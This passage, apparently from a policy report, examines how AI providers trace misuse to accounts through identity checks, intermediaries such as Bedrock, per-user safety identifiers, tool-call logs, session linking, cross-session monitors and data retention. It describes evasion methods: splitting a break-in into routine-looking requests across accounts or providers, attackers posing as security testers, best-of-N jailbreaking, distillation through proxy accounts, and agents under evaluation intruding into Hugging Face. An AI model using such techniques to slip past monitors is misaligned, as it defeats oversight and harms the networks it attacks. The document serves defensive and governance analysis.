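This supports accountability, because a false name does not reliably hide who is using an account, and a laboratory that knew this might be deterred. However, the method depends on volume. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for expert data analysis looks harmless alone but becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one ability. An agent that works on one network for one night through one borrowed account leaves far less activity to compare. Its operator may also have no public profile or product plan to match against the traffic.

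Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular laboratories with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check the underlying data. The company also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in the same announcement that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the distillation accusations as a new round of American technology controls. It is hard to doubt that the campaigns happened, though the link to a particular laboratory depends more on Anthropic's word. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks in the same month, and it quotes a White House memo that describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

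Moonshot and DeepSeek continued after being named. In its September report, Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. These totals can't be compared directly with February's, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detection. Anthropic could close the laboratories' accounts, but they could replace them, and it had no contract with them worth enforcing.

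A larger penalty would have to come from another source, such as government sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a bill, which a House committee advanced in April, that would create a public list of the organisations responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them. A government could impose those sanctions based on traffic records alone, regardless of the names on the accounts.

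Anthropic has since changed its own approach in the same direction, and now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all together, instead of banning each as it turns up. It may also demand ID from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail to provide it. Here suspicious conduct prompts the identity check, whereas the check usually comes first. This is probably a better use of the check, because the burden falls on accounts that already look suspicious, but it can only work on accounts whose conduct Anthropic can see.

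### How far stronger checks reach

Supporters of verification can reply that imperfect checks are still useful, because every false or borrowed account costs money and stronger checks raise the price. Okta makes this argument for sign-in credentials locked to a physical device, like the security keys that OpenAI requires of individuals in Daybreak. It concedes that they won't stop a determined person from opening an account, but expects them to make mass registration by bots unprofitable. Okta had not yet seen such credentials in any sign-up fraud that it tracks. This is weak evidence at best that they deter fraud, because Okta sells this kind of product and fraudsters may prefer services that don't require it.

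The effect of each control depends on how the wrong person got in.

| Route | Stronger identity check | Hardware key at login |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Makes each account harder and dearer to open | Adds a cost per account but does not test the name |
| Real identity lent or sold | Requires a willing person, then passes | Little effect, as the holder can hand over the key or log in for the buyer |
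| Stolen credentials | No effect, as the real customer already passed | Blocks most stolen passwords but not a copied API key |
| Leak through a trusted partner | No effect on people whom nobody checked | Helps only if every user at the partner needs one |

The extra cost matters more the sooner an account is banned. Suppose a borrowed identity costs $30, roughly the price of the black-market iris scans. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day. If Anthropic banned every account after one day, the identity would add about 3.5 cents to the cost of each exchange, which would hurt a business that sells access at a discount. If accounts lasted a month, it would add about a tenth of a cent. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that an identity check and fast detection are much more effective together than apart.

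$30 would hardly deter someone who needs only one account for one attack. The further evidence that trusted-access programmes require might stop them, because a year-old business registration, certified testers and a recent client contract are much harder to buy than a stranger's face scan. Fraudsters still target these programmes. Anthropic listed security research schemes, along with educational and startup accounts, among the routes that fraudsters exploited most, and strengthened verification for all three.

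Hardware keys do little to protect an agent that runs overnight, because they are checked only at login and the agent's software relies on an API key that a thief can copy. Okta proposes replacing permanent API keys with tokens that expire after a short time, so that a thief might have access for an hour instead of three weeks. But in the setup Okta recommends, the agent's software gets each new token by presenting a stored secret, and a thief who copies it can keep requesting tokens until somebody changes the secret.

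## Products and cloud platforms that stand between provider and user

Providers can also lose track of who is using their models without anyone breaking a rule, because software companies build the models into products and sell those products to other businesses.

### Who knows whom

A company might sell a coding tool that uses Claude to write, run and fix software. The company accesses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from many companies through one cloud account. A retailer buys the tool for its developers, and one of them starts an agent.

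| Link | Contract | Who checks whom | Where the usage records are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and AWS | A commercial agreement between the two | Each checks the other in negotiation | With AWS |
| Anthropic and the tool's maker | Anthropic's own terms for Bedrock customers | AWS when it opens the cloud account; Anthropic may ask for more | With AWS, plus the maker's own logs |
| Tool's maker and retailer | The tool's subscription terms | The maker, as thoroughly as it likes | With the maker |
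| Retailer and developer | An employment contract | The retailer, on hiring | On the retailer's systems |
| Developer and agent | None | Nobody | On the developer's machine, if the tool keeps logs |

The contracts follow a different path from the data. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells Claude on Bedrock, while AWS sells some other companies' models, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic therefore has a direct contract with the tool's maker. Anthropic's terms let the maker serve its own customers and require the maker to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and how it uses the model. They give Anthropic no similar right against the retailer or the developer, who agreed only to the tool's terms.

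The cloud company may keep the records. Anthropic says that data retained from Bedrock stays in AWS, but that Anthropic handles the data itself when customers use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product. InfoQ (2026) quoted AWS in June as telling customers of one new Claude model on Bedrock that retained data would leave AWS's boundary. Either the two companies disagree or one statement is out of date. InfoQ also reported that, for earlier models, providers never saw what Bedrock customers sent. Under an older version of its Bedrock terms, Anthropic received figures on each customer's usage volume and notices of harmful content, but not the content itself.

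### One attacker among 200,000 users

Suppose the coding tool has 200,000 users, and all their requests reach the provider through one account. One user's agent breaks into a hospital's booking system, and the provider's automatic filters flag some of the requests.

The provider can immediately name the tool's maker, which did nothing wrong, but it can't name the user unless the requests contain a name. The maker probably can, because it has the user's login and payment details and may know their employer. The provider can refuse the flagged requests one by one, but if nothing in them distinguishes one user from another, the only account it can close is the maker's.

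OpenAI tells customers in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may temporarily revoke a whole organisation's access to its most cyber-capable models if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds and the organisation hasn't given each user an identifier. The revocation appears to last seven days unless the customer appeals successfully. If one user of a coding tool with 200,000 users triggered a revocation, the other 199,999 would lose access to the model too.

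Some invented numbers show why a provider would hesitate. If one user in 10,000 did something this serious each year, the tool would have 20 incidents. If each led to a separate seven-day suspension, the model would be unavailable for 140 days of the year. A provider is unlikely to do that to a large customer, and the customer can probably guess this. Even one suspension would be expensive, though, so the threat still gives the maker a good reason to watch its users. It does very little to deter an attacker, who would lose one coding tool for a week and could subscribe to another.

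Providers have tried to deal with this by holding the intermediary responsible, asking for an identifier for each user, enrolling users directly, or forbidding customers to pass their access on to others.

### Making the intermediary responsible

Of these, a contract that makes the software company responsible for what its users do requires the least from the provider. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through the customer's application. It also forbids reselling or leasing access to the account. Under a version for US government buyers, the customer must not let its users break the law or OpenAI's policies.

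Anthropic's terms on Bedrock have similar clauses. Anthropic may suspend the customer if it reasonably believes that any of the customer's users is breaking the rules. If the hospital sued Anthropic over the break-in, and the claim concerned the user's violation of the usage policy, the tool's maker would have to defend the claim and pay any judgment. The terms generally limit damages to the previous 12 months' fees, but that limit doesn't apply to this duty.

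There is a good case for putting the duty on the product's maker. The maker can look up who was logged in, close one account and leave the others alone. It may also know better than the provider what normal work in its product looks like. But the maker pays for the monitoring, and every extra check at sign-up will put off some honest customers.

The contracts let the maker decide how much checking is enough. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make users register and log in. It suggests linking accounts to a Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook login, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. This is sensible advice for an ordinary chatbot, but a maker could follow most of it and still know only the email address of the person whose agent broke into the hospital.

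Intermediaries can reliably pass some of a provider's conditions on to users. When GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5 to its coding assistant, it told users that the model required data retention so that Anthropic's safety classifiers could work. A product can enforce this condition by withholding the model from anyone who hasn't accepted it, but it has no comparable setting to enforce "attack only systems you have permission to test".

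The maker also earns money from the users it is supposed to police. Until something goes wrong, a provider can't easily tell a maker that watches its users closely from one that only signed the contract. OpenAI's planned reviews of outside services that connect users to its models may help if they examine how those services monitor users, and not only the companies that run them.

### Sending an identifier with each request

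A provider can act more precisely if the maker labels its traffic by user. OpenAI asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string of characters that stays the same across all of one user's requests. It recommends creating the string by hashing the user's email address or username, which means running it through a formula that always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to reverse. The provider can then see that 500 suspicious requests came from the same user without receiving that user's name.

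In the coding-tool case, OpenAI could cut off one identifier, after human review and warnings, without affecting the other 199,999 users. When OpenAI notifies the tool's maker of a warning or deactivation, it includes the identifier. The maker looks up the identifier in its own records, finds the user, and can then close the account or answer a court order. Neither company has all the information, but together they can connect the agent's requests to an account.

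Sending identifiers takes the maker very little programming and protects users' privacy fairly well. Of the four approaches, it probably gives a large product the most benefit for the effort. However, OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. A maker that doesn't send them risks having its whole account suspended, which will persuade a careful company more than a careless one.

More than one intermediary can also stand between the provider and the user. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers' models, tells its customers to send a stable identifier for each of their users. If they don't, all their requests share one identity, and a block triggered by one user can affect the whole account. OpenRouter combines the identifier it receives into a new hashed identity and never forwards the original value. To trace that identity to a name, the provider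 would need help from OpenRouter and then from the developer. Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, also lets developers attach a safety identifier.

User identifiers are only as reliable as the company that assigns them. A dishonest company could assign a new identifier to every request, so that no user seemed to do much. Even an honest company might let people try its product without logging in. OpenAI then accepts a session identifier, which the user can replace by starting a new session. Where logins are required, a blocked user may return with a new email address. OpenAI tells developers that its blocks work only if they stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the strength of a block depends on the developer's sign-up checks.

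Mistaken blocks can also be hard to undo. Under its separate rules for dangerous biology and chemistry, OpenAI can block an identifier completely, and it says it cannot currently unblock one. To restore access for a user blocked by mistake, a product's maker might have to issue a new identifier, which it must not do for a user who was blocked correctly.

OpenAI's advice also leaves open whether a provider could recognise the same person in two products. The strings will match if both makers run the same email address through the same formula, but not if one of them starts from an internal customer number or mixes in a secret value. An attacker banned by one maker could then sign up with the other without the provider recognising them.

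The main limitation for autonomous use is that the identifier represents a user rather than an agent. A developer running ten agents looks like one busy person. A retailer's automated build system also looks like a person, even if it sends requests all night under a shared service login. Blocking the identifier would stop all the agents behind it, which is useful in an emergency, but it wouldn't reveal which agent attacked the hospital or who started it.

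### Enrolling the end user directly

Anthropic has a further verification process for people who want fewer cyber restrictions inside another company's product. A user of a participating coding tool asks the tool's maker for an enrolment link, opens it, and signs in to Anthropic's verification website. The user confirms that the two accounts belong together and applies to the Cyber Verification Program. Once approved, the user turns on the new access for that platform. The links expire quickly, and Anthropic doesn't offer its highest tier, Specialized Access, by this route.

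The user now has a relationship with both companies. Anthropic has checked a name and can withdraw one person's or one business's access without affecting the rest of the platform. If 400 of the tool's 200,000 users enrolled, Anthropic would know who those 400 were but learn nothing new about the rest, whose requests would still face the default blocks. Focusing identity checks on users with relaxed safeguards seems right, though it wouldn't help identify an attacker who had never enrolled.

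To enrol, a user needs a platform that supports enrolment and must give identity details to a company it may never have bought from directly. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Platforms may also set stricter eligibility rules than Anthropic. Anthropic accepts individuals for Defense Access, but according to a reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, the programme was available to enterprise teams and not to individual plans.

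It also leaves the platform in control of who can use the retailer's profile. Anthropic can verify the retailer, but the platform manages the logins and presumably has to tell Anthropic which requests come from the retailer. A weak password or a software error could give an outsider the retailer's permissions.

When a maker seeks the separate approval it needs to offer the relaxed safeguards to its own customers, Anthropic's rules depend on how much control those customers get:

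- In a managed service, the maker's staff run the model and review the work before the customer receives it. Anthropic accepts applications.
- In a constrained product, customers use something built on the model but can't direct it or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications at the Defense Access level only, and requires data retention.
- An unconstrained product is anything else that customers use, including any product in which they can write prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications.

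The coding tool is unconstrained because its purpose is to let users write instructions for the model. Its maker therefore can't get the blocks lifted for all 200,000 users, so each business or individual has to enrol separately. In effect, Anthropic wants either to know who is steering the model or to be told that outsiders can't steer it.

Customers have some influence over a model even when a product doesn't let them prompt it. For example, a scanner might read a customer's code and return a list of weaknesses. The customer chooses the code, so they could upload code stolen from a competitor and receive a guide to attacking it. Anthropic asks who uses a product and how they interact with it, but the product's maker still has to notice a bad customer.

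### Forbidding customers to pass access on

By default, OpenAI does not allow Daybreak customers to resell their access, forward other people's requests, build the access into a product, or otherwise let outsiders use it. If customers comply, every user works for a company that OpenAI has vetted, and no long chain of intermediaries separates OpenAI from the user.

The participant terms allow exceptions with OpenAI's written consent, but the extra terms for the government version of the programme are stricter. They also exclude general corporate security and commercial product development, and they limit contractors to the approved government work, so a defence company with access for a government project can't use it to protect its own offices.

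The ban is hardest on organisations that have no security team. A small clinic is unlikely to run its own penetration tests and would normally buy a product or hire a firm. OpenAI addresses this with a partner programme that lets approved companies embed capabilities in "bounded product workflows" or run managed services with their own trained staff. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the partners that were to use the models to protect their customers. So OpenAI and Anthropic both prefer services in which a vetted company's staff operate the model, and products that limit what a customer can make it do.

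OpenAI backs the ban with some technical separation. A company that also serves customers through OpenAI has to confine Daybreak to internal projects. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted security model, accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list. This should stop a thief who copies a key and uses it from elsewhere, but not an approved company that secretly forwards outsiders' requests, because those requests would arrive from the company's own server. To catch the forwarding, OpenAI would have to notice that the work looked wrong for that company.

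The ban also doesn't affect the original case. The coding tool's maker never had Daybreak, so its users get ordinary models, which OpenAI allows customers to build into products. The agent that attacked the hospital was subject to the standard safeguards. Either they failed or its individual steps looked harmless enough to pass.

### Why Bedrock customers have had to wait

Cloud platforms complicate this because they may not offer something that the provider's conditions depend on. An earlier version of Anthropic's guidance, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, listed the Cyber Verification Program as unavailable on Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, although Microsoft Foundry customers could apply.

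An AWS customer can prove ownership of a cloud account by creating a special role in it with a command that Anthropic supplies, which only an administrator should be able to do. Anthropic also normally requires that people be able to review the warnings its automatic systems raise about programme members. The main obstacle on Bedrock is that it doesn't yet support that review.

On the other cloud routes, access to records seems to matter more than which company runs the cloud. A customer of Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data, can apply for any tier. Google's customers can now join too, but on Google Cloud Agent Platform they must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location they use.

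OpenAI allows Bedrock customers into Daybreak. It lists Bedrock versions of GPT-5.6 models for both Blue and Red, and a separate Bedrock services agreement applies to customers who use them. The restriction on Anthropic's programme therefore comes from Anthropic's review requirement and Bedrock's current features, and not every provider has to impose it.

Anthropic makes one exception, for Bedrock customers who are exempt from its data-retention rules. They can join now, even though Anthropic has agreed not to keep their work for later review. It probably gives exemptions only to organisations it already trusts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to exempt customers. Other Bedrock customers have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let them hold monitoring records in cloud storage they control. For now, Anthropic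 is relying on what it knows about the exempt organisations instead of having people review their stored work. If one of their agents attacks somebody through a series of steps that each look routine, Anthropic may have no record of the attack, even though it knows who the customer is.

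## What a provider can see of a customer's agents

Even a provider that keeps every record sees an agent only through the messages that the agent's software exchanges with the model. The case for deterrence requires that someone can see misuse by a customer's agents. If that someone is the provider, the case depends largely on what those messages show.

Visibility means what a provider can observe or reliably infer about how customers use its model. In the overnight penetration test, the provider observes the request to scan an address but can only infer that the scan took place.

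### What reaches the provider

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. The paper assumes that a provider logs the input, output, time, session and account for each call to its model, and sees nothing beyond those calls.

| Question about the agent | What reaches the provider | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| What is it trying to do? | The prompts, including any instructions and earlier conversation they contain | A plan that the customer's software keeps to itself |
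| What did it ask to do? | The model's replies and every tool call it requested | The code behind the customer's tools |
| Did the action happen? | Whatever result the customer's software sends back | Whether the software ran the tool call, and whether the result is genuine |
| Was a person watching? | Approvals and corrections that appear in the conversation | Reviews that take place on the customer's own systems |
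| Was another model involved? | Requests to this provider's models | Requests to other providers, or to a model on the customer's machines |
| Who is responsible? | The account, the key and the time of each request | Which employee or agent used the key |
| Who was harmed? | Only what the tool results happen to mention | The effect on third parties |

A provider may be unable to tell from a log whether an agent's action really happened. Developers often test an agent by giving it invented results, so the log of a real break-in could match the log of a test word for word.

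A single tool call can also set off thousands of actions. If the model writes a program that tries to log in to 5,000 machines, the provider has the program's text but learns which logins succeeded only if the customer's software sends back the output. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that runs on the agent's machine and records every program started, file accessed and host contacted, even when the agent uses a script to do the work. A provider can't see this activity on a customer's machine unless the customer arranges it. However, some providers encrypt the model's reasoning before returning it, so only the provider can read why the agent acted, though the customer may know exactly what it did.

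Customers can also divide work between providers. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, together with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Each company's logs could cover only the work its own model did.

### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls to show what a provider can learn about its customers' agents. The calls came from the company's public API, which thousands of customers use to run agents of their own design.

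Claude read each tool call in context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one meant it seemed to be working independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores.

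Most of the activity was low-risk, and nearly half of it was software engineering. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk. One of the riskiest groups, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, consisted of calls to build backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as ordinary development work.

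Anthropic found that 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude inferred these figures from text. If a customer instructs the agent to ask before deleting files, Claude can infer that a safeguard exists, but it can't check whether the customer's software enforces it. Another customer might have an engineer review all of the agent's work before using it, and that review might never appear in the conversation.

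Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. But it also acknowledges that people may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them, which would make the true figure higher, so the 73% is probably better read as a rough estimate than as a ceiling.

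Anthropic also couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones. It had no way to tell whether customers' software carried out the financial trades that Claude ordered, and it believed that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. The calls about stealing API keys could have come from either a criminal or a safety researcher.

The sample represents tool calls, not agents or customers. One coding agent that makes 1,000 calls counts as much as 100 customer-service agents that make ten each, so the study doesn't show that 73% of agents have a human involved. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out groups of activity with too few calls or customers. That suits a study of ordinary use, but it would tend to hide a lone attacker doing something unusual.

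A human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more independence, may do more of the complex work. Whatever the reason, the customer is less likely to have someone who would notice an agent going wrong on a complex task.

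The study probably understates what Anthropic can learn about a customer it already suspects. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from reading the conversations, but the company's enforcement staff can read prompts when they investigate. At the start of the night, though, the penetration-testing firm's agent is one of many that nobody has a reason to investigate.

### Linking requests to the same agent

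The most important limitation for deterrence reported in the study is that Anthropic had "no reliable way" to group separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. This grouping, called session linking, means working out which requests belong to the same agent or task. Without a reliable way to do it, Anthropic's researchers had to analyse each tool call separately and couldn't reconstruct the longer sequences the calls belonged to.

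In the basic tool-use cycle, each request includes the conversation so far, so a provider that reads the twelfth request can also see the previous eleven steps. That works for an agent that keeps one continuous conversation, but the customer's software may instead divide a job among several sub-agents that each start a new conversation. It may also shorten or remove old messages to save space, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns developers that they can recover removed messages only if they have stored them. A company that runs hundreds of agents on one API key sends all their requests to the provider mixed together.

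Claude Code is different because Anthropic wrote the scaffold as well as the model. It can link requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish, so Anthropic could measure things that it couldn't measure for its customers' own agents:

- The median turn, from when Claude started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.
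- New users let Claude work without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, this rose to over 40%.
- Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them were still watching.

A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, so the company could count people as well as tool calls. But these measurements cover one product that people use overwhelmingly for software development, so they provide little information about an agent that a penetration-testing firm has built for itself.

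### Twenty requests that add up to a break-in

Suppose an attacker's agent breaks into a company's network overnight using twenty requests to a model. The attacker's software holds the overall plan and starts a new conversation for each request. In the first five, it asks the model to make a table of the services running at certain addresses. In the next four, it asks which of the programs are out of date. It then asks four times for help with a script that checks whether a login works, and three times for the settings in a configuration file, one of which is a password. In the last four, it asks the model to sort a list of staff accounts, compress a folder and copy it to online storage.

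An IT department might make any of these requests on an ordinary day. How much a provider can detect depends on how the attacker sends the requests and how widely the provider looks.

| How the attacker sends the requests | Check on each request | Check on one account's history | Check across accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All through one account | Twenty routine tasks | The whole sequence | Adds little |
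| Five through each of four accounts | Twenty routine tasks | Four short, ordinary jobs | The whole sequence, if something connects the accounts |
| Ten to each of two providers | Ten routine tasks at each | Half the sequence at each | Half the sequence at each, unless the providers compare records |

A provider that checks one account's history might find that the address scanned in the third request appears again in the login script, and that the password from the configuration file appears soon afterwards. This is much better evidence than any single request provides. However, an authorised tester could produce the same sequence, so linking the requests still doesn't show whether the network's owner had agreed to the work.

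An account can also cover too many people. The coding tool's 200,000 users share one account, so the provider may not be able to tell them apart unless the tool's maker labels requests by user.

To link accounts, the provider has to find something they share, such as a payment method, a network address or a target. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it stores data, instead of checking each interaction and discarding it, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks over multiple sessions and accounts. Searching more widely also produces more false matches. For example, two testing firms that work for the same client will share a target even if they have no other connection.

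*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much combining a user's sessions improves detection, using 336 cases that included harmful tasks split across sessions. A detector that examined each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of its alarms were correct. The paper's method, which keeps a running list of the potentially harmful components each user has obtained, caught 75.0%. A simpler detector that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72.0%, so most of the improvement seems to come from combining sessions rather than from keeping the list.

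The test covered only two kinds of harm, and each attacker used only one user ID. Isak and Dressman's method can recognise an attack only if experts have listed its components in advance.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in real traffic, where attackers are rare. Isak and Dressman's results imply that about 95% of their method's alarms were correct. If roughly half of the test cases were attacks, the method wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the innocent ones. If 20 of the coding tool's 200,000 users were attackers, a detector with the same error rates would catch 15 of them and flag about 7,100 innocent users. Such a detector may be good enough for deciding whom to examine more closely, but not for closing accounts automatically.

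A real operation followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software split the attacks into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the sustained activity, which peaked at several requests per second. Over the next ten days, the company investigated the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

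This shows that a provider can catch an attacker who splits up the work. But the volume of activity helped expose the group, as it did in the distillation campaigns. The group also broke into several networks even though it used Claude Code, where Anthropic has an unusually good view of what users do.

### Reasons to think providers see enough

These gaps are easy to overstate. A provider has the text of an agent's work, which often includes file names, commands, addresses and the model's own reasoning. Many security systems work with much less, such as the time and size of a network connection.

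Reading the text of tool calls helps a provider detect attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found that metadata alone was not enough, and proposed a detector that reads the names, inputs and results of tool calls. Because the detector examines a whole session after it has finished, it is better suited to investigating an agent than to stopping one. *InferD* (2026), which describes decoy AI servers designed to attract attackers, found that a single request from an agent reveals little, but a continuing session of tool calls reveals structured intent. Both findings support the view that tool calls reveal an agent's purpose if someone can piece them together.

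An attacker also can't hide everything from the model and still get useful help. The attacker's software can remove a victim's name or reword a web page before sending it, but Chocron and colleagues argue that the agent can't do the job if the software removes content that matters to the task. They tested this with agents that communicate with people, browse websites and carry out cyber tasks. Their argument is persuasive for each step of an attack but less so for the attack as a whole, because the model can fix a login script without being given the purpose of the earlier requests.

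Providers can also look for patterns in far more activity than people could read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system Anthropic built to monitor agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. One of the paper's examples is a request to click a button on a website, which could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and checking that request alone wouldn't show which.

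The system first has a model summarise each interaction in a few hundred tokens (short chunks of text). It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and has the model write a report on the overall pattern, citing particular interactions. If the report suggests misuse, a member of staff reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although nobody had listed this among the harms to look for.

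Human reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of individual interactions accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues acknowledged that the reports on overall patterns were harder to evaluate. Aside from known testers, the worst behaviour they had found by February 2025 was some advertising spam, so the system had not yet been tested against anything like the espionage campaign.

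By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The company compared unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical use, and checked its records against outside reports of attacks.

Independent evidence is less encouraging. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that AI monitors had substantially more trouble recognising unsafe behaviour by agents that operate computers than by ordinary chatbots, even when the monitors could read the agents' reasoning or used more advanced methods such as hierarchical summaries. The models and monitors have since improved, but nothing suggests that agents are now as easy to monitor as chatbots.

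The optimists' best argument is that providers increasingly run the agents themselves. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) promotes Claude Managed Agents, a service that gives customers' agents a place to run code and keeps a lasting log of each session. Customers can see a list of sessions and, within each, every tool call and its result in chronological order. Anthropic presumably holds the same records, subject to its rules on who may read them.

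The provider's record therefore includes two things that the February study had to infer or do without. The provider knows which events belong to the same session, and when a customer approves or denies a tool call, the service records the decision as an event linked to that call. The record doesn't prove that a person thought about the decision, or even made it, since a script could send the approval through the API. It is still far better evidence than a guess based on a conversation.

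Customers choose whether to use a hosted service like this. A company with nothing to hide may move its agents there for convenience, while someone who wants to avoid attention can keep using the ordinary API with their own scaffold. The provider could therefore see the most about the agents that least need watching. Even in the hosted service, the provider cannot independently see what happens to the owner of a system that an agent reaches.

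### How research on visibility has developed

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses certain AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. It considers three ways to increase visibility: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It argues that companies offering models as a service are well placed to provide all three because they can see a system's inputs and outputs by default.

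Chan and colleagues noted that a company might choose not to collect the data out of respect for privacy, and that a user might build an agent from several companies' systems, none of which looked significant alone. More fundamentally, the 2026 autonomy study showed that a provider can hold every input and output and still not know which of them belong to the same agent.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of their activities, which human agents don't do automatically, but that AI agents also work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines existing identifiers. An API key or login token belongs to one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across several services or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. A network address may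 change, and several people may share it. The paper proposes dedicated agent identifiers partly to fill these gaps.

People outside the providers see even less. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studied 177,000 publicly available tools for agents and compared several ways of monitoring their use. Anyone can study public tools, but they can learn little from download counts about who uses them. Providers' data can link activity to particular groups of users, but outsiders need the provider's agreement to see it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the European Union's AI Act for relying largely on reports that companies make before a product goes on the market, and recommends ongoing visibility into how agents behave in practice.

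More recent work combines evidence from different places. AgentSpy monitors the agent's machine, and InferD collects evidence from a decoy that an attacker may contact. Chocron and colleagues try to connect the victim's evidence with the provider's.

They illustrate the need for this with the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed that something was wrong with its evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was responsible. That became clear only when the two investigations connected, even though both companies had capable security teams and OpenAI was running the agents itself.

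Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plant a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it. For example, the body could put an unusual reference number in a reply to a scammer's agent. It then gives the provider the text and a narrow time window, and the provider searches its logs for a match. If attackers reword whatever their agents read, the body would instead plant a distinctive combination of topic and style that the agent needs for its task. In tests, the method reliably found the right session.

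The method can't trace an agent that has already finished, because someone has to notice the harm while the agent is still reading content that the authorised body can influence. The provider must also have kept the relevant logs. When the method works, it identifies an account, and the provider can then use its identity records to find out who is answerable for the agent.

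## How long usage records are kept and who may read them

Tracing an agent to an account works only if the provider still has the relevant logs. Many large customers have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider discards their prompts and the model's replies after processing them. If the penetration-testing firm had this arrangement, the provider would know the next morning how much the firm had used the model and what to charge, but it would no longer have the text of any tool call.

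Under zero retention, automatic safety classifiers still check each request as it arrives and can block it, but they can't compare it with what the customer sent in other conversations.

### Why detection needs memory

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. That many similar requests from one account are an obvious warning sign, but a system that discards each request can't count them.

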